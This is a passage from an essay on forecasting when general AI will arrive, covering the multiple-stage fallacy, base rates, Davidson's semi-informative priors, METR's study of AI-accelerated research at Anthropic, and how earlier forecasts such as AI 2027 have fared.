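The word "given" is easy to neglect. Suppose there is an even chance that current methods are strong, in which case each premise has a 95% chance, or weak, in which case each has a 50% chance. Before learning anything, a forecaster would give every premise 72.5%, and multiplying that figure by itself five times gives 20%. But the premises succeed or fail together. The correct calculation is

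0.5 × 0.95^5 + 0.5 × 0.5^5 = 40%,

twice as much. Each success makes it more likely that the methods are strong, and so raises the chance of the next.

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who had survived the first four stages was plainly stronger than he had looked at the start, so 50% was too low for the fifth.

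Long chains also push estimates down in other ways. People hesitate to assign a step 98% even when they should, and they forget other routes to the same outcome. The final estimate also depends on how many steps the forecaster divides the same argument into. Five steps at 80% each give 33%, while ten give 11%.

Every specific claim in a forecast makes the whole forecast less likely to be true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledges this about his own work, a month-by-month scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research during 2027. He says vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is valuable to work out specific hypotheses even when any particular one is unlikely.

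A direct estimate is a useful check on a forecast made by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. If a forecaster's first four probabilities multiply to 2%, but comparable products reached the market within the same period 20% of the time, she has probably counted the same doubt several times.

### Would a general system escape the base rates?

In all the historical cases, people did the work of turning the demonstration into a service. Engineers connected the product to other systems, managers reorganized departments, and researchers fixed the faults. A system that could do any office task could do most of this work itself. It could read a company's documents, write the missing software, test the result and train the staff. It could also do AI research, so its remaining weaknesses might not last long. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people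 at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. On this view, the history of electricity or of Watson can't show how fast general AI will spread, because an electric motor could neither redesign a factory nor invent a better motor.

Evidence for the part about research came in November 2026 from METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measurements, which spent 11 weeks studying how AI affects research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that since October 2025, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its internal capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. People still controlled the work and mostly used the models as assistants.

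Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The result changed some forecasts a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even the most aggressive version of a forecast they had published less than three months earlier gave that speed-up less than a 4% chance. They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

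The likelihood ratio applies to models as well as to products. If a rival model had given the speed-up a 30% chance, the result would favour the rival by more than 7 to 1. That is a good reason to abandon the old forecast and to be careful with the old model. One of the new estimates, February 2027, comes from rerunning that model and keeping only the runs that matched the 1.7. But a model that has just missed badly may be wrong in other ways too, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not establish why it failed. Their simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

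How surprising the METR result was depends on what a forecaster already knew. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic itself had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Anyone who had believed that figure had little left to revise. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi suspects that many of the large revisions in November were corrections people should have made months before, and worries that some are now going too far. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

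In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam replies with data on the tasks that AI companies give their own systems. After Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible requests, the systems could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

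A gap of that size would close quickly if the real figures grew as fast as the benchmark figures have. Even a hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings, or about 28 months at 4.2 months per doubling. Naam's more important finding is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But his data don't come from Anthropic, the company that METR studied, so he and METR may both be right. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not, so the other inputs remain in dispute.

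Even a system that did its own integration would remove only part of the delay, because licences, clinical trials and customers' trust would still take time. It could shorten the wait most in ordinary software, where the fastest products already took a year or less.

The objection also assumes that the general system exists. Often that is exactly what the demonstration is supposed to prove, so nobody can use the objection to dismiss the base rate without first arguing for the system. A forecaster can include both possibilities by weighting them. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that a system able to do its own integration arrives in time, an 80% chance of the service if it does, and the base rate of 20% if it doesn't:

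0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%.

If the chance of such a system is 5%, the answer is 23%, and if the chance is 60%, the answer is 56%. Much of the disagreement between people who trust historical rates and people who reject them is about how high that chance is. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress until 2030 will slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, which is a reason to avoid setting the chance near 0% or 100%.

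### Semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses the long record of failure to build AGI without assuming that AGI will arrive like any earlier product. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has never happened. He treats each year since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After n failures, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. There had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of at least one success in the 16 years to the end of 2036 was about 20%.

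Davidson rejects this figure because the rule implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year. He replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/X. In the version he prefers, the chance of success within the next m years, after n failures, is

m / (X + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where X = 2. To choose a better X, Davidson looks at reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and settles on a range from 100 to 1,000. With X = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. It is about 1% with X = 1,000 and 9% with X = 100.

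A trial can be a year, or it can be a given percentage increase in the total work AI researchers have done or in the computing power developers use. Both were growing fast, so the percentage definitions fit more trials into the same period and raise the estimate by a factor of two to four. Davidson weighted the versions, left some probability that AGI is impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

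This flexibility lets the calculation account for the self-improvement argument. With X = 300 and 70 failures by the end of 2026, the chance of success in the next ten years is 2.6%. If AI doubled the pace of research, so that each year counted as two trials, the chance would be 5.1%.

These numbers are low because the method ignores everything researchers have learned since 1956, except that they have not yet built AGI. Davidson intended the result as a starting point to be revised with further evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, for example, would raise a probability of 8% to 44%. He also shows that the failure to build AGI so far is weak grounds for pessimism, because a person could get much below 5% by 2036 only if they had expected in 1956 that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

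The first-trial probability is the weak point, because it affects the answer more than anything else and Davidson admits that his reasons for choosing it are only suggestive. A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's guide to the method, calls the approach useless because "first trial" has no clear meaning. That is too harsh, since the method at least makes forecasters state an assumption they would otherwise leave hidden.

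Davidson also tried a version in which researchers must achieve several separate goals to reach AGI. This lowered the probability in the early decades but hardly changed the estimate for 2036, because researchers may already have met some of the goals by then. So a long list of requirements is a weaker argument for a late date once researchers have worked on them for decades.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

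Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They couldn't by 1985, and they still can't. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions were similar to other people's, and predictions that had already failed were similar to those still open. A forecast of "about twenty years" is therefore weak evidence by itself.

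Recent optimists have also missed dates, some by less. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported such a share for September 2026, a year after that range ended, and only for its own code. Another forecast gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Clay problems in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, less than 11 months after that deadline. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 was rated mostly false.

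Cautious forecasters erred in the other direction, underestimating progress. In 2021, professional forecasters working with the researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to reach about 13% within a year, but it reached 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent records on short-range questions gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI achieved a gold-medal score in July 2025. The institute found in 2026 that its median expert still seemed to substantially underestimate progress on benchmarks.

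A detailed model can still produce a bad forecast if one of its inputs is badly wrong. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines predicted growth in computing spending well. But its input for gains from better algorithms was 30% a year, while the actual figure was about 200%, according to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

AI 2027, the scenario by Lifland and others, is unusually easy to grade because it contains so many numbers. In early 2026, they graded it themselves in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The 65% figure is an average by category,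 which they preferred because almost half of the predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%.

In August, the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, partly after dropping some old predictions. Then METR's result put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters' own dates also became later during 2025, and then the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts should change with new evidence, but swings of a year or more within months suggest that readers should treat any single date as very uncertain.

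Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, has one of the better long-range records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his 2021 forecast for the next five years as mostly right. He put AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, three years too late, and expected a wave of AI propaganda that didn't come. He became known partly because this forecast did well, so his record is weaker evidence about forecasters in general than it would be if someone had picked him before the results were in.

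Forecasts of benchmark scores have often been too low, and forecasts of machines replacing people have often been too early, which fits the long delays between ability and use. Exceptions include the SWE-bench prediction, which was too high, and a 2025 survey in which forecasters expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn. Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell who is well calibrated, so a past record justifies only a modest adjustment.

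More forecasts can be checked at the end of 2027. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's reply to the scenario, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by then, while Lifland and colleagues expect AI research to be fully automated. If AI has tripled the pace of research by that date but people still direct it, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong. Whether the sceptic was right will depend on what he meant by "meaningfully".
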